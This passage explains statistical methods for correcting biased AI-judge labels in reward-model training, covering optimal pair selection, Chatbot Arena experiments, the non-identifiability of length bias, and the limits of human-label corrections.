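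The pairs that look most informative can therefore be useless by themselves. Du and colleagues measure the information that remains about θ after estimating the bias as

A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

Here A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. In the example, if s is the share of pairs of the first kind, A is proportional to 4 − 3s, and the information about θ that remains when the bias is unknown is proportional to 9s(1 − s).

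| Share of first kind | Apparent information | Remaining information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, chooses pairs by the remaining information and gives more weight to errors in θ that would change the policy more. (In statistics, a "nuisance" is a quantity that has to be estimated but isn't itself of interest.) The program chooses all the pairs before it receives their labels, then fits both parts of the model.

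The fit also uses a trusted sample of human labels, which depend on θ alone, so they add to A but not to the overlap. How much the judge's labels add to this sample depends on which biases the model allows. If the model allows bias on every feature in the reward, the judge's labels give information only about the sum θ + a, and all the information about θ itself comes from the human labels.

In a simulation with 3,840 human labels and 3,840 judge labels, a model that ignored the judge's bias had 39 times the regret of a model that included the correct bias feature. A model that allowed every possible bias had 5.7 times the regret of the correct model, because it could learn only from the human labels. More labels would reduce its regret, but the model that ignored the judge's bias would remain biased.

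### The Chatbot Arena test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two chatbots' answers is better. Du and colleagues used an archive of 49,635 of these comparisons and the verdicts of 17 AI judges. They tried 15 budgets, combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each one on 15 random splits of the data. Proxy regret is regret measured against a reward fitted to a separate set of human votes.

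The closest comparison is a matched design that uses the same features, budgets and final fit, but chooses pairs by the apparent information.

| How the program chose judge-labelled pairs | Mean proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels of any kind | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
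| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted design had 29.1% lower mean proxy regret than the matched design and did better in 14 of the 15 splits. It also did better on average for 15 of the 17 judges. The gain tended to be larger for judges whose bias overlapped more with the reward features, as the theory predicts.

The practical benefit is less clear. Accuracy on human votes rose by only 0.06 percentage points over the matched design. D-optimal design, which ignores the judge's bias when it chooses pairs, was nearly as good. With at least 256 human labels and 1,024 judge labels, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may have smaller biases.

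The human budgets also leave out some of the human labels the program used. It learned its reward and bias features from a separate set of 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, and the reference reward came from the same set. Developers with that many human labels could simply fit a reward to them, so the method makes most sense when they can reuse the learned features for new tasks.

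### When the model of the judge is itself wrong

In practice, nobody hands the program a correct list of the judge's biases. It has to learn the bias features from earlier pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. Du and colleagues show that with n new judge labels, a proportional number of new human labels and m earlier pairs, the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + C/m,

where Φ and C depend on which pairs the program selects. The second term comes from errors in the learned bias features, and collecting more new labels does not reduce it.

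Du and colleagues showed that a design with a lower Φ can have a higher C. They simulated people who were indifferent between the options and a judge that picked the first one 60% of the time. The reward feature differed by 3, 2 or −1 between the options. The matched design favours pairs with a difference of 3, where a preference for the first option could come from the reward or from the option's position. When the program was given the correct bias feature, the matched design had more than twice the regret of random selection, and the adjusted design had the lowest regret of the three.

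The ranking of the two designs changed when the program had to learn the bias feature. With 960 new judge labels and 960 new human labels, the matched design had lower regret after 240 or 480 earlier pairs. The two designs were about equal after 960 earlier pairs, and the adjusted design had lower regret after 1,920. A program that uses its model of the judge to choose pairs is more exposed to mistakes in that model. The Arena test had 8,575 earlier comparisons and at most 1,024 new judge labels, conditions that favour the adjusted design.

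### What judge labels alone cannot separate

The two equations in the example gave the right answer because the model assumed that people do not care about length. If people might also value length, the judge's labels cannot show how much of its preference they share. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a model that gives each answer i its own quality θ_i. The judge picks answer i over answer j, shown in that order, with probability

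σ(θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + κ),

where x_i is a property such as length, c is the judge's bias towards it, and κ is the bias towards the first position. Adding δx_i to every quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability the same. Judge labels can therefore determine only the apparent quality, θ_i + cx_i. They can determine κ, because the same two answers appear in both orders.

More comparisons do not help determine c. Xu and colleagues took 48 sets of answers labelled by real judges, fixed c at different values and refitted everything else each time. The fit was equally good at every value of c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

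Programs that are said to remove a length bias from such labels still return a value for c, because they add an assumption about which values are plausible (a prior). The usual prior is that quality is unrelated to length, so the program counts any part of apparent quality that correlates with length as bias. Whether this improves the ranking depends on whether the assumption is true.

Xu and colleagues first tested correcting for bias on 30 answers about the Moon, which they wrote from true and false statements. They added empty elaboration to some of the answers, independently of how many statements were true. Top-k recall is the share of the k best answers that a method places in its top k, with k = 5 here. Correcting for elaboration raised it from 0.50 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.56 to 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the stronger judges found all five of the best answers without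 correction. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43.

With a simulated unbiased judge, the correction lowered top-k recall from 0.86 to 0.79. The program still estimates a bias, which should be zero, and chance correlations between quality and length lead it to remove some real quality.

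Xu and colleagues therefore propose a test in which developers collect a small number of pairs with trusted labels and switch the correction on only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more trusted pairs, the test never switched the correction on in 6,000 decisions where length was a real sign of quality. Those decisions came from only 60 sets of answers, so the error rate could still be as high as 6%. Where the correction would have helped, the test switched it on only 34% of the time with 10 trusted pairs and 59% with 40.

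Their other remedy is to write a short and an elaborate version of the same content and assign both the same quality. A comparison between the two then depends only on c and κ, much like a matched pair in the layout example. This makes c measurable from judge labels, but it measures how much the judge favours elaboration, and calling that a bias still assumes that people do not share the preference.

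### What human labels buy

Labels from people on the same pairs can show how far their preferences differ from the judge's. But adding a few of them to a large set of judge labels hardly helps. In the example with correct points, a reward model fitted to judge labels on the second kind of pair learns a weight of 0.750, and replacing 1,000 of 100,000 judge labels with labels from people raises the weight only to 0.752. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried combining human and AI feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

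Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate the judge's error. The judge also labels the pairs that people labelled, and the program minimises

(average loss on judge-labelled pairs) − (average of [loss with the judge's label − loss with the person's label] on human-labelled pairs).

With enough human labels on the second kind of pair, the correction brings the weight to 1. If people labelled only the first kind, where the judge's discrepancy has the opposite sign, the correction would lower the weight from 0.75 to 0.62. Xia and colleagues reduce this problem by counting human-labelled pairs more heavily when they resemble the judge-labelled ones. As with reweighting after active selection, this works only for kinds of pair that people sometimes labelled, so if a program selects unusual pairs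 for the judge, people need to label some of those pairs too.

In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, policies trained with the corrected methods performed nearly as well as policies trained entirely on clean labels. Some of those clean labels came from other models used in place of people, so the results partly show that the methods can make one model's labels agree with another's.

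The number of human labels also limits how precise the correction can be. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that the variance of an unbiased correction of this kind has a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, unless the judge's errors are perfectly predictable. If ρ is the correlation between the training signals from human and judge labels on the same pair, unlimited judge labels can at best reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times its value with human labels alone. At ρ = 0.7, 1,000 human labels combined with judge labels can therefore give at best the same precision as about 2,000 human labels alone.

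Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by accepting some of the judge's bias. If the squared bias equals the variance of the best unbiased correction, the best compromise keeps half of the bias and halves the expected squared error. With ten times as many human labels, it keeps only 9% of the bias. Unlimited judge labels would not change either percentage. Their method estimates the right balance during training and did better than earlier corrections when human labels were scarce.
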